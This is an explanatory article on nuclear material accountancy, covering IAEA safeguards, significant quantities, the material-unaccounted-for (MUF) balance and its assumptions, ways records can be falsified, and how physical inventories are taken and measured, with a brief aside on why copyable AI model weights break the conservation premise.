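# Nuclear material accountancy and why it depends on a conserved quantity

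## What nuclear accountancy protects, and against whom

Nuclear material accountancy means measuring and recording the plutonium, uranium and thorium that enter, leave and remain in a nuclear plant, so that missing material shows up as a difference between the records and the stock. Plant operators use it to protect their property, and governments use it to guard against theft. Its best-known user is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which has inspected civil nuclear programmes since 1962 to check that states are not using them to make weapons.

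Accountants track these materials because they are the hardest part of a nuclear weapon to get. A weapon needs fissile atoms, which split when struck by neutrons of any energy, even slow ones, and few occur naturally in usable form. Mined uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which is not fissile, and only about 0.7 percent fissile uranium-235. Because the two are the same element, ordinary chemistry cannot separate them, and concentrating uranium-235 requires an enrichment plant. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 captures a neutron and then decays twice, and separating it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel takes a further step called reprocessing.

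The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sorts materials by how much of this work remains. Plutonium and high enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) are "direct use" material, which can be made into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. So is uranium-233, which forms from thorium in a reactor. Low enriched, natural and depleted uranium are "indirect use" material, as is thorium.

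Diversion is the removal of nuclear material from declared peaceful use for weapons or for purposes unknown. Inspectors depend on the words "purposes unknown" because, as the IAEA (1985) explained in a booklet on safeguards at fuel cycle facilities, they spare the agency from having to find out what became of diverted material. Inspectors therefore don't need to find a bomb or a bomb programme to establish diversion.

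### Two adversaries

Nuclear material may be taken by the state itself or by an insider at the plant. A government that has promised to run its nuclear industry peacefully may divert its own plutonium, with the plant's operator, guards and bookkeepers all helping. An insider has authorised access to the plant, some knowledge of how it runs and the time to act, and steals from an employer and a government that both want the material kept safe. The IAEA watches for diversion by states, while national authorities watch for theft by insiders, with the IAEA as an adviser.

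*Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017) quotes an early American statement of the difference. US officials presumed that the managers and staff of the country's own plants would follow national policy, so any diversion at home would probably be small and involve one person or a few. That presumption does not hold when the state itself is suspected of diverting material.

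A state also has far better means of hiding a loss. It can overstate what a plant shipped or threw away, or understate what came in. It can borrow material from another plant during an inspection, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. The IAEA therefore cannot rely on a state's records alone and makes its own measurements. In a 1985 booklet, the IAEA compared this with airport security, where staff treat every bag as though it might hold something forbidden without suspecting any particular passenger. It also described itself as an international auditor and supposed that deterrence mattered in very few cases, if any, because states sign safeguards agreements voluntarily. But in the 1990s the IAEA had to strengthen its methods after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some of the states that had signed.

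Accountancy is harder to rely on against an insider, because the thief may work in the accounts office. *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes*, a 2015 IAEA guide, recommends that one employee calibrate the scale and weigh a container, and that another, acting independently, enter the result in the records. It also recommends that the accounting manager be independent of the departments that handle the material. Kikuchi, a former executive director of Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, doubts that vetting staff and making them work in pairs is enough, because terrorists could take an honest employee's family hostage. He wants measured accounts as well, because they do not depend on judging anyone's character.

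Accounts do not physically stop anyone from taking nuclear material, though. The IAEA acknowledges in a booklet on strengthened safeguards that safeguards alone cannot ensure the physical protection of material, which it leaves to states.

### The treaty and the division of work

The state's duty to open its nuclear material accounts to inspection comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect on 5 March 1970. Five members count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

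The treaty's negotiators left the details to agreements between each state and the IAEA. In 1970 a committee settled what such agreements should contain, and its text became the IAEA's *Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known in the field by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Paragraph 29 makes material accountancy "a safeguards measure of fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance (mostly seals and cameras) as complements.

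Paragraph 30 requires the IAEA to report a result for each material balance area, which is a zone of a plant where staff can measure the stock inside and every transfer in or out. The IAEA must state how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is, but somebody still has to decide whether the figure means anything.

The main accounting procedures begin once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so they exclude mines and ore-processing plants. They stop when the IAEA determines that material has been used up, or that nobody could practicably recover or reuse it. Paragraph 14 also contains a large exception, which lets a state take material out of safeguards for a non-weapon military use, such as a submarine reactor, after arranging the terms with the IAEA and promising not to make explosives from it.

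In this framework, the operator measures the material and keeps the ledger. A national authority collects and reports the operators' figures, and the IAEA verifies the reports. According to an IAEA account of these state systems, the committee's basic idea was that a national organisation would, as far as possible, lay the foundations for international safeguards. INFCIRC/153 accordingly obliges the IAEA to make full use of the state's system and avoid duplicating its work, but also to check its findings by independent measurement and observation. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares the arrangement to financial accounting and inventory control, but warns of "vast differences". An obvious one is that nobody knows the amount of plutonium in a process tank as exactly as a bank knows a customer's balance.

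In the European Union, the European Commission does much of what a national authority does elsewhere, under the Euratom Treaty, which came into force in 1958, twelve years before the NPT. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, traces Euratom's safeguards mainly to a commercial need. The United States was the largest supplier of nuclear material in the 1950s and would export it only for civilian use that it could trace. A second motive was to keep Germany from developing nuclear weapons. Euratom's test is wider than the IAEA's, since the Commission must make sure that material is used only for its intended purpose, even when no weapon is involved.

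The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) also applies directly to any person or undertaking that sets up or runs an installation using nuclear material. It replaced a 2005 regulation and took effect on 6 July 2025.

Accountancy has remained central to safeguards through several reforms. The IAEA once applied a standard set of checks to each type of plant, but it now designs its inspections around each state as a whole. When explaining that change to its members, the IAEA (2014) wrote that accountancy and its verification in the field would remain "at the core" of safeguards.

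### How much, and how soon

Inspectors need numbers to apply the terms "significant quantities" and "timely". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which the IAEA cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. It allows for what a weapon-maker would lose in processing, so it differs from a critical mass. The time limits are based on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given form of material into the metal parts of a weapon. The table lists the current quantities and conversion times beside the detection goals in the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary.

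| Material and form | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures or scrap | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated (spent) fuel | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
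| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so the weight a thief would have to move depends on the enrichment. In fuel enriched to 4 percent, 75 kg of uranium-235 comes with 1,800 kg of other uranium. For natural uranium, the IAEA sets the quantity at 10 tonnes, which contains about 70 kg of uranium-235.

In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, repeats its earlier argument that the significant quantities for plutonium and high enriched uranium are technically indefensible and should be cut by a factor of about eight. The new values would be 1 kg for plutonium and about 3 kg for uranium-235 in high enriched uranium. The group also finds the table inconsistent with itself. At the top of the low enriched range, 375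 kg of uranium at 20 percent enrichment contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity by the low enriched rule. Further enrichment would turn it into 79 or 80 kg of uranium at 93.5 percent, which contains about 74 kg of uranium-235, or three significant quantities by the high enriched rule.

The IAEA's 1985 booklet attributes the agency's numbers to "technico-political judgement and consensus", and the agency never claimed to have derived them from physics alone. The booklet adds that inspections designed to detect a larger amount still have some chance of detecting a smaller one. Both points are fair, but neither answers the objection that, if 1 kg of plutonium is enough for a weapon, a state could take several weapons' worth and stay below the amount that inspectors plan to detect.

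The conversion times, by contrast, are cautious. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested every process it needs, has made and tested the weapon's non-nuclear parts, and lacks only the material, so a less prepared state would need longer. It also leaves out the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the device.

Even so, inspectors could sometimes meet a detection goal and still arrive after the weapon parts were finished. Plutonium metal could be made into parts in 7 to 10 days, but the goal for detecting its absence was one month. The 1985 booklet acknowledges that timeliness goals also reflect conditions at the plant and the inspectors' resources, so the one-month goal was based partly on how often the IAEA was able to inspect. The 2001 glossary allowed longer goals for states in which the IAEA had concluded that there was no undeclared material.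 Today the IAEA sets the frequency of its checks in a separate plan for each state.

A diverter can also choose the pace. In an abrupt diversion, a state removes a significant quantity in a single action, though the IAEA may also count a smaller removal as abrupt if it takes a large share of the declared stock. In a protracted diversion, the state removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over one accounting period. Spread over a year, 8 kg of plutonium comes to about 22 grams a day. Quick detection matters most for abrupt diversion, so inspectors make extra checks of the stock between the main inventories. Speed helps less against protracted diversion because no single removal is large enough to notice. Inspectors have to rely on the balance for the whole period and on how precisely the plant can measure.

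Insiders can also steal material either abruptly or over a long period, and under the 2015 IAEA guide, plants should prepare for both. The guide sets no 8 kg threshold for insider theft. Each national authority decides what amounts its plants must be able to detect and how quickly, and the guide's stated aim is to detect the unauthorised removal of even a single item. Kikuchi explains that the amounts differ from country to country because the IAEA's quantities are based on concern about nuclear explosives, while a national authority must also consider who might steal the material and what other harm they could do with it.

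Whichever way nuclear material leaves a plant, the plant ends up with less of it. This isn't true of some other valuable things, such as model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. Developers store weights as files, and a thief who copies the files leaves the originals where they were. Nuclear accountants seldom have to ask what must be true of a thing for its owner to discover its loss by accounting, but anyone who wants to guard weights with their method needs to ask this first.

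## The material balance and the conservation it assumes

Nuclear accounting begins with a boundary, because material can only be missing from a defined area. The IAEA and the state divide a plant into one or more material balance areas (MBAs), the zones in which staff can measure the stock and every transfer, and the operator keeps a separate account for each. The European Nuclear Society's glossary describes the area as a walled-in space, which fits most plants, but the boundary does not have to be physical. For example, the IAEA allows a state to group small holders of nuclear material at several sites into a single "catch-all" area.

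Each area has key measurement points, where the material is in a form that staff can measure. They measure flows at some points, such as the bay where material arrives or the station where they assay waste before discarding it, and stock at others, such as a storage vault.

The form of the material affects where to draw the boundary. In a plant that makes plutonium fuel, plutonium oxide powder arrives in sealed cans, which staff can weigh and sample, and leaves in welded fuel rods, which they can count and scan. In between, workers blend the powder, press it into pellets, and bake and grind the pellets inside glove boxes. At any moment, some of the plutonium is in hoppers and some is dust in the filters. If the boundary ran through the middle of the production line, staff would have to measure moving powder, so it makes more sense to draw it at the stores where the cans and rods are kept.

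Pillay (1989), in *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, a manual for a Los Alamos National Laboratory course, likewise tells designers to choose boundaries across which staff can measure every transfer. The manual also recommends fitting the accounts to the plant's schedule. If the stock in one part of the process is hard to measure, the operator can draw up the balance when that part is empty.

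Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss. If the whole plant is one area, the operator does not report movements between rooms to the IAEA, and an accountant may learn that plutonium is missing but not which room it left. But every extra boundary needs its own measurements. Most plants therefore have a single area, according to the IAEA's accounting handbook, while large fuel factories and reprocessing plants often need several. INFCIRC/153 also lets a state request a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors can then balance what enters and leaves the step without studying how it works.

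The accountant's work inside the boundary depends on whether the material is in items or in bulk. Most reactors and fuel stores hold items, such as fuel assemblies, which staff can count and identify by number. The count should match the books exactly, and any difference means someone has made a mistake or taken something. Fuel factories, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants handle bulk material as powder, gas or liquid, and a small difference is normal there because no measurement is exact.

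### From conservation of mass to MUF

The equation behind the accounts comes from the conservation of mass. In the opening chapter of Pillay's manual, J. T. Markin starts from the requirement that, for any area and any period:

ending inventory − beginning inventory = inputs − outputs

This holds exactly for the true amounts, but nobody knows the true amounts. If an accountant moves every term to one side and uses measurements instead, the result would be zero with perfect measurements and no loss, and in practice it seldom is. The result is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

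**MUF = beginning inventory + increases − decreases − ending inventory**

The first three terms make up the book inventory, the amount that should be present. The last term is the physical inventory, the amount that staff find. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain.

*Material Accountability* (Avenhaus, 1977) illustrates the difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory with a sketch by the Bavarian comedian Karl Valentin. A delivery man hands a landlady a birdcage and tells her that her canary is inside. She takes the physical inventory by looking, and finds no canary. He replies with the book inventory: he put the canary in himself, shut the door carefully, watched the cage all the way and found no hole in it, so the canary must be there.

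Avenhaus also disliked the name "material unaccounted for", because staff have usually accounted for the material, though with measurement errors. He would have preferred "book-physical inventory difference", but the older term was already in agreements and treaties. US rules use "inventory difference", which is closer to what he wanted.

Suppose a plutonium fuel plant begins the year with 120.0 kg, receives 400.0 kg, ships 395.0 kg and finds 124.2 kg at the end. The table compares this year with one in which someone also takes 8 kg without recording it.

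| Plutonium (kg) | Ordinary year | Year with an 8 kg theft |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning inventory | 120.0 | 120.0 |
| Receipts | 400.0 | 400.0 |
| Shipments | 395.0 | 395.0 |
| Book inventory | 125.0 | 125.0 |
| Ending physical inventory | 124.2 | 116.2 |
| **MUF** | **0.8** | **8.8** |

The theft lowers the physical inventory by 8 kg, but the book inventory stays at 125.0 kg because nobody recorded the removal. MUF therefore rises by the amount taken.

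MUF would be 8.8 kg whether the plutonium left in a lunchbox, in a drum of waste or through a drain. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a page of software documentation, makes the same point that the balance requires no assumption about the route of a loss. Guards and cameras, by contrast, cover the routes that somebody anticipated.

A puzzle from Avenhaus shows how much an accountant can learn from totals alone. Two bottles hold equal amounts of wine, one red and one white. Someone moves a spoonful of red into the white, stirs, and moves a spoonful of the mixture back. The first bottle now contains exactly as much white wine as the second contains red, even if the mixture was poorly stirred. Each bottle holds as much wine as before, so the red wine that moved to the second bottle must have been replaced by an equal amount of white.

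The IAEA's handbook treats MUF as an estimate of what might have been available for diversion, so a MUF of 8.8 kg doesn't prove theft. Whether it is alarming depends on how precisely the plant can measure. MUF also excludes losses the operator already knows about. The operator records accidents and discovered thefts in the ledger as "other loss", and entering the 8 kg there brings MUF back to 0.8 kg.

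The ending inventory of one period is also the beginning inventory of the next, so an unexplained loss appears in MUF only once. If nobody acts on the 8.8 kg, the following year starts from 116.2 kg, and the theft has no further effect on MUF.

### Material that changes into something else

Uranium and plutonium are not strictly conserved, because nuclear reactions turn one element into another. A reactor burns uranium-235 and makes plutonium out of uranium-238. Plutonium-241 turns into americium even in storage. Almost all the mass remains, but the amount of plutonium changes without anything crossing the boundary.

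The ledger has two entries for such changes. "Nuclear production" adds fissionable material that forms when uranium or thorium absorbs neutrons in a reactor or accelerator. "Nuclear loss" subtracts material that has changed into other elements or isotopes by burning in a reactor or decaying in storage.

A reactor operator cannot weigh the new plutonium because it is sealed inside intensely radioactive fuel, so the operator calculates the amount from the reactor's heat output. Splitting roughly one gram of uranium or plutonium yields one megawatt-day of heat. A reactor that runs at 3,000 megawatts of heat for 300 days produces 900,000 megawatt-days, so it has split roughly 900 kg. Calculating how much plutonium has formed takes more steps and also depends on the fuel's composition and its place in the core. The IAEA therefore requires reactor operators to record both the total heat and the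 location of each fuel element.

Decay is easier to calculate. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14.3 years, so 4.7 percent of it decays in a year. If a tenth of the fuel plant's opening 120 kg were plutonium-241 and stayed there all year, the plant would lose about 0.57 kg of plutonium to decay. An operator who forgot this would report a MUF 0.57 kg too high. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so 100 kg of it loses only about 3 grams a year.

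Changes like these don't affect the method's reliability as long as someone can calculate them. MUF is the difference between the expected stock and the measured stock, and a calculated decay lowers both by the same amount. A thief also can't use decay to conceal a theft, because nobody at the plant can alter a half-life.

The figure for a reactor is less trustworthy than the figure for decay because it depends on the operator's own records. An operator who understated the reactor's heat would also understate the plutonium, and could later remove the unrecorded plutonium without creating a deficit in the books. Inspectors therefore compare the accounting records with the operating records. When the fuel is later dissolved at a reprocessing plant, the plutonium can also be measured directly as a further check.

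### What the equation needs

The method therefore does not require strict conservation, but it does require four things: amounts of the material can be added together, the accountant knows of anything inside the boundary that creates or consumes it, staff can measure what crosses the boundary, and removing some of the material leaves less of it.

In *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances*, a study of a West German plant that made highly enriched uranium fuel, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu (1980) write MUF as a sum over every batch, with a plus sign for opening stock and receipts and a minus sign for shipments and closing stock. The sum makes sense only if the total for two batches is the same whether they are separate or mixed, which is true of kilograms of uranium.

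The "effective kilogram", which the IAEA uses to judge how much attention a site needs, is not conserved when uranium of different enrichments is blended. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. One kilogram at 90 percent counts as 0.81 effective kilograms and one kilogram at 10 percent as 0.01, for a total of 0.82. Blending the two gives 2 kg at 50 percent, or 0.50 effective kilograms. An account in this unit would show a loss of 0.32 although nothing had left the building. Operators therefore keep the ledger for enriched uranium in grams, with one column for total uranium and another for the fissile isotopes.

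The second column is needed because a thief could replace enriched uranium with the same weight of natural uranium. Total uranium would still balance, and only the uranium-235 balance would show a loss. Enrichment also conserves uranium-235, since the plant concentrates it without making any. In an example from Avenhaus, 249 units of natural uranium at 0.72 percent uranium-235 become one unit at 80 percent and 248 units of waste at 0.4 percent. The amount of uranium-235 is about 1.79 units before and after.

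An unknown sink produces a false loss. The usual cause is hold-up, the material that stays in pipes, filters and process equipment and that a count can miss. If 2 kg settles in the ducts of the fuel plant, staff find 122.2 kg instead of 124.2 kg and MUF rises to 2.8 kg. If a cleaning crew recovers the 2 kg the next year, MUF falls by the same amount. The IAEA notes that operators recover some hold-up, such as material plated onto the walls of fixed pipes, only when they dismantle the plant. If a plant appears to lose a few kilograms this way every year, a thief who takes small amounts over a long time can blame hold-up for the missing material.

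An unknown source is more dangerous, because it can cancel a real loss. Suppose 8 kg of plutonium enters the fuel plant's stock without appearing in the books, and somebody takes 8 kg. The staff still find 124.2 kg, so MUF is still 0.8 kg. For some quantities the plant itself is the source. Avenhaus mentions the chemical oxygen demand, a measure of pollution, of waste water from bottle factories. The pollution arises inside the factory, so nobody can balance it by comparing what enters with what leaves.

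Measurement problems at the boundary usually start with waste, which leaves in many small lots, each containing a little plutonium mixed with a lot of other material. If 3 kg of plutonium leaves the fuel plant in drums that nobody measures, MUF is 3.8 kg in a year without any theft. An unmeasured delivery lowers MUF and could hide a loss. The requirement to measure transfers applies only to authorised ones. Stolen material appears in MUF because nobody measures it as it leaves.

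The last condition, that theft leaves less material behind, is so obvious for plutonium that safeguards manuals hardly discuss it. If a state takes the plutonium from a can and refills the can with something else, the number of cans stays the same, but the plant has less plutonium, and measuring the contents can reveal the loss. If a thief could photograph 8 kg of plutonium and build a weapon from the photograph, the staff would still find the full 124.2 kg at the end of the year. MUF would be 0.8 kg, the same as without the theft, and better scales would not help. Model weights present this difficulty because a thief can copy them. Failures of the other conditions distort MUF, but the accountant can often correct it with better measurements or calculations.

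### Estimating a stream by difference

An operator who cannot measure the material inside part of a process may be tempted to use the "by-difference method" described in Pillay's manual, which estimates that material by subtracting the measured outputs from the measured inputs. The estimate can be useful for running the plant, but a balance that uses it cannot reveal a loss, because the estimate counts any missing material as still in the process.

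Suppose that the fuel plant produces waste and nobody measures the plutonium in it. The accountant assumes that whatever did not turn up elsewhere must have gone into the waste:

waste = 120.0 + 400.0 − 395.0 − 124.2 = 0.8 kg

With 0.8 kg entered as a decrease, MUF is zero. In the year of the theft, the same calculation gives 8.8 kg of waste, and MUF is zero again. It would still be zero if the thief took 50 kg, because the accountant has defined the waste as the amount that makes the balance close.

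The statistical part of the IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) calls a MUF meaningless when the waste figure behind it was estimated by difference. Even a bad measurement of the waste leaves some chance that a large loss will be visible, but an estimate by difference removes that chance by making the MUF zero. An inspector who did not know where the waste figure came from might mistake the zero for excellent bookkeeping.

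Some indirect estimates avoid this flaw because they use evidence from outside the current balance. Pillay's manual also describes estimating hold-up in glove boxes from the amounts that earlier cleanings recovered. Such an estimate may be poor, but if somebody takes 8 kg, the cleaning records do not change to offset the loss. A reactor operator's calculation of plutonium is acceptable for the same reason, since it starts from the heat the reactor produced.

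### The same balance in other industries

The equation is not specific to nuclear material, and Avenhaus wrote his book largely to show where else it applies. He had worked on safeguards at the Nuclear Research Center in Karlsruhe, and he thought the IAEA's system could be a model for international controls on air and ocean pollution. He believed more than 40 states had been able to agree on the system because accounts are objective, while surveillance depends on inspectors' impressions.

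In plants that processed copper, lead and zinc, Avenhaus reported, about 17 percent of the incoming material ended up in waste or hidden stocks. To find the unit that wasted the most metal, managers divided these plants into many balance areas, roughly one for each main processing unit, and drew up a balance for each every day. Weighing errors hardly mattered beside losses of that size. But a plant that handles one tonne of plutonium a year with an accuracy of about 1 percent has a serious problem, he pointed out, because a bomb takes only a few kilograms.

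A West German mint is a closer match for a nuclear plant, because silver is worth stealing. The mint that Avenhaus describes melted about 4,000 silver bars a year, or 120 tonnes, to make some 17 million collectors' coins. It recycled the scrap and recovered silver from the acid bath that cleaned the metal. Its balance for a three-month production run had a standard deviation of 35.6 kg, or 0.12 percent of the input. When one mint scrapped an old furnace, workers found more than 80 kg of silver that had collected inside over several years. Avenhaus was not surprised that the balance for any single run had failed to reveal it. At the price he gives, about $140 a kilogram, the silver was worth a little over $11,000, an error that a mint can tolerate.

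The mint could account for ordinary coins more easily because it could count them individually. According to Avenhaus, a thief could steal coins undetected only by secretly returning material to the process so that the staff counted it twice. This created a false source that covered the loss, much as a state might cover one by borrowing material from another plant during an inspection.

The method also works outside safeguards. Burning fossil fuel releases a known amount of carbon dioxide, and the atmosphere gains less than that. Scientists can use the difference to estimate how much has gone into the oceans and living things. Environmental authorities can do the same for sulphur in an oil refinery. Sulphur that enters in the crude oil and doesn't leave in the products or accumulate on site must have gone elsewhere, for example up the chimney. Estimating by difference is legitimate in these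 cases because the aim is to find the size of an unmeasured stream, but it fails in safeguards because that stream may be theft.

Avenhaus found that managers of plants that process precious metals often recorded what came in and went out but did not compare the books with a count of the stock. They relied on physical barriers to keep the metal in. If the barriers failed, the books would still show metal that was no longer there.

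### Why consistent books are not enough

The IAEA's handbook uses banks to explain what accountancy adds to locks and guards. A vault that nobody opens needs little accounting, because a thief would have to break in. Once many employees handle the money every day, locks protect less of it and the accounts matter more. Accounts can reveal a theft by any route, but only after the money has gone.

The handbook makes this claim on the condition that nobody has tampered with the accounts. Bookkeeping rules test whether the entries agree with one another, and a careful thief can make false entries agree. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore divide diversion into two kinds. A diverter can leave the records alone and hope that the loss is too small to distinguish from measurement error, or falsify the records so that the balance "evens up".

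An operator could hide 8 kg of missing material in the fuel plant with either of two false entries. One is to list the ending inventory as 124.2 kg when only 116.2 kg is left, perhaps by claiming that some empty cans are full. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is then 0.8 kg, and every sum in the ledger is correct. Only someone who checks the cans independently of the operator's list will discover the loss.

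The operator could instead record shipments of 403.0 kg when only 395.0 kg left for the customer. The book inventory falls to 117.0 kg, the true stock is 116.2 kg, and MUF is again 0.8 kg. An honest count of the stock does not reveal the deception this time, because the false figure is for shipments, but the customer's measurements can. Under IAEA rules, the receiving plant first enters the shipper's figure, and if its own measurement is lower, it reports a "shipper/receiver difference", here 8 kg. But a state that controls both plants can make their records agree, so the IAEA has to verify flows as well as stocks.

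The handbook compares the IAEA to the outside auditors who examine a bank's accounts to guard against dishonest managers, and national inspectors to the bank's internal audit. Unlike the value printed on a banknote, the label on a drum of uranium oxide records only what somebody measured or claimed. An inspector who does not want to rely on that label has to weigh the drum and measure how much uranium it contains.

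## Taking and checking the physical inventory

The ending inventory usually takes the most work of the four terms in the material balance, because staff have to find and measure all the nuclear material in the area. Operators typically do this once a year. Safeguards staff call the operator's count a physical inventory taking and the inspectors' check of it a physical inventory verification. According to the IAEA's accounting handbook, a balance based on such a count is the only way the operator can make sure that no significant loss has gone undetected.

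### One inventory from start to finish

The plutonium fuel plant in the earlier example should hold 125.0 kg according to its books. Well before the count, its accountants write a plan and a separate schedule. The plan describes what staff will do and how, including which instruments they will use and how they will respond if MUF is large. The schedule assigns people, rooms and dates.

On the chosen day, staff stop all transfers, because a can that moved during the count might appear on two lists or on none. They then empty the production line. In a complete cleanout, they collect the powder and pellets, sweep out the glove boxes, change the filters and put what they recover into containers. The plant loses production meanwhile, but nearly all the plutonium ends up where staff can measure it.

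A plant that processes liquids may do only a drain-down. Workers drain the solution from the pipes and process vessels into tanks, where they can measure its volume and take samples, but they do not scrub or rinse everything upstream. This is quicker than a cleanout but leaves more residue, which the accountant has to estimate, usually less accurately than staff can measure a full tank. Some plants keep running during the inventory, and staff measure or estimate the contents of the equipment while it operates.

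Suppose the fuel plant does a complete cleanout. An inventory team goes through it room by room and lists every batch, which is material that shares one set of measurements. A batch may be a single can or a group of similar ones. Each container has a number and a tag giving its batch, contents and weight. Once team members have listed a container, they stick on a label in a different colour from the tag so that nobody lists it again. The IAEA also advises having different people prepare and check the lists.

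If an inspector sealed a can after an earlier measurement, the plant's procedures may let staff use that figure instead of measuring the can again. Staff weigh the other containers, take samples where needed and wait for the laboratory results. A code in the report shows whether each figure comes from a new measurement, an older one or another plant. The final list might show 60.0 kg of plutonium in cans, 55.0 kg in fuel rods, 7.0 kg in scrap and an estimated 2.2 kg still in the equipment, or 124.2 kg in all.

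The accountant now checks the list against the ledger for mistakes. Somebody may have entered a shipment twice, or typed 2.31 kg for a can that weighed 2.13 kg. The accountant can use the original weighing slips to find and correct such mistakes, but not small measurement errors. If the books still show 125.0 kg after the corrections, the accountant enters a MUF of 0.8 kg, which brings the ledger down to 124.2 kg.

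The IAEA receives two documents within 30 days of the inventory, normally through the national authority. The physical inventory listing gives the contents of each batch, and the material balance report gives the totals and the MUF. Inspectors can start work before these documents arrive, on the day after the count ends, using the operator's itemised list and the ledger.

### Counting items and measuring bulk

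The IAEA treats material as items when staff can identify each unit individually. A numbered can of powder is an item, but the powder becomes bulk material once someone pours it into a hopper. Fuel pellets are solid objects, but they count as bulk because a plant has too many to number.

Item accounting means counting the units, checking their identity and confirming that nobody has tampered with them. If a reactor's books list 300 fuel assemblies, staff should find 300 assemblies with the right serial numbers and all their rods in place, and MUF should be zero.

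Inspectors cannot reach some items during an inventory. Many reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings, so an inventory can fall due while the core is closed. Inspectors then rely on a seal that has been in place since the previous inventory, and examine the fuel when the operator next opens the core.

In bulk accounting, the errors in hundreds of weighings and analyses hardly ever cancel exactly, so staff expect a nonzero MUF. Many plants need both bulk accounting and item counting. A fuel factory can put the store of finished assemblies in one balance area, where counting is enough, and the powder and pellet lines in another. An unexplained difference of 0.8 kg would be a serious anomaly in the first area but might be normal in the second.

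### What the instruments measure

To find the amount of plutonium in a can of powder, staff weigh the can and analyse a sample of the powder, because weighing alone cannot distinguish plutonium from the other material. Suppose a full can weighs 3.60 kg and the empty can weighs 1.32 kg, which leaves 2.28 kg of powder. If the laboratory finds that the sample is 87.7 percent plutonium by weight, the can holds 2.00 kg of plutonium. For a liquid, staff can multiply volume by concentration, so 400 litres at 5 grams of plutonium per litre also contain 2 kg.

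The sample has to represent the whole can or tank. If solids have settled at the bottom of a tank, even a perfect analysis of liquid from the top will give the wrong total. Staff therefore mix the contents before taking a sample.

The table shows what the main methods measure and what staff still have to find out by other means.

| Method | What it measures | What staff still need to know |
|---|---|---|
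| Weighing | Mass of the material, after subtracting the container | The fraction that is uranium or plutonium |
| Tank measurement | Volume of a solution | Its concentration |
| Chemical titration | Amount of a reagent that reacts with the uranium | The proportions of the isotopes |
| Mass spectrometry | Ratios between isotopes | The total amount, unless they add a tracer |
| Gamma-ray spectrometry | Energy and intensity of gamma rays | How much radiation the material and container absorb |
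| Neutron coincidence counting | Neutrons that arrive close together | The proportions of the isotopes and the effect of other substances present |
| Calorimetry | Heat from radioactive decay | The proportions of the isotopes |

In a titration, a chemist adds a reagent of known strength until its reaction with the uranium is complete, then calculates the amount of uranium from the amount of reagent used. The IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, titrates portions containing about 40 milligrams of uranium. A mass spectrometer turns atoms into ions and separates them by mass and charge, and the strengths of the resulting beams give the isotope ratios.

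Chemists can also use a mass spectrometer to find the total amount, by a method called isotope dilution. They add a known quantity of an isotope that is rare or absent in the sample. Suppose they add 1 milligram of plutonium-244 and the instrument measures 50 atoms of plutonium-239 for each atom of plutonium-244. The sample must contain about 49 milligrams of plutonium-239, slightly less than 50 because its atoms are lighter. Spilling some of the mixture doesn't affect the result, because the ratio stays the same.

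Other instruments work from outside the container. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a gamma spectrum shows which isotopes are present and, with suitable calibration, in what proportions. A splitting nucleus usually releases several neutrons almost at once, so inspectors can use a neutron coincidence counter, which counts neutrons that arrive together, to distinguish fission in plutonium from most of the background. Uranium splits by itself too rarely for this, so they place a neutron source beside it to cause fissions and count the resulting neutrons.

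These outside measurements are quick and leave the can closed, but are usually less accurate than weighing followed by chemical analysis. Hydrogen or fluorine mixed with the plutonium can also change the neutron count. Inspectors therefore tend to use counters on many containers and laboratory analysis on a few.

Operators and inspectors can use the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) to judge whether a measurement is good enough. The IAEA's glossary defines a target value as the uncertainty that an ordinary industrial laboratory or a safeguards inspector should be able to achieve in routine work. It applies to a single result, such as one laboratory's analysis of one sample or one neutron count of one can, and is given as a percentage of the measured amount. For a can containing 2 kg of plutonium, an uncertainty of 1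 percent is 20 grams.

Each target has a random part and a systematic part. Random errors vary from one measurement to the next, so averaging repeated measurements reduces them. Systematic errors stay the same over a series. If a scale reads 0.1 percent too high, weighing the can a hundred times will not remove the error, but weighing a standard of known mass can reveal it. Accountants later combine the errors of all the measurements into one uncertainty for the whole balance.

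### How many containers inspectors check

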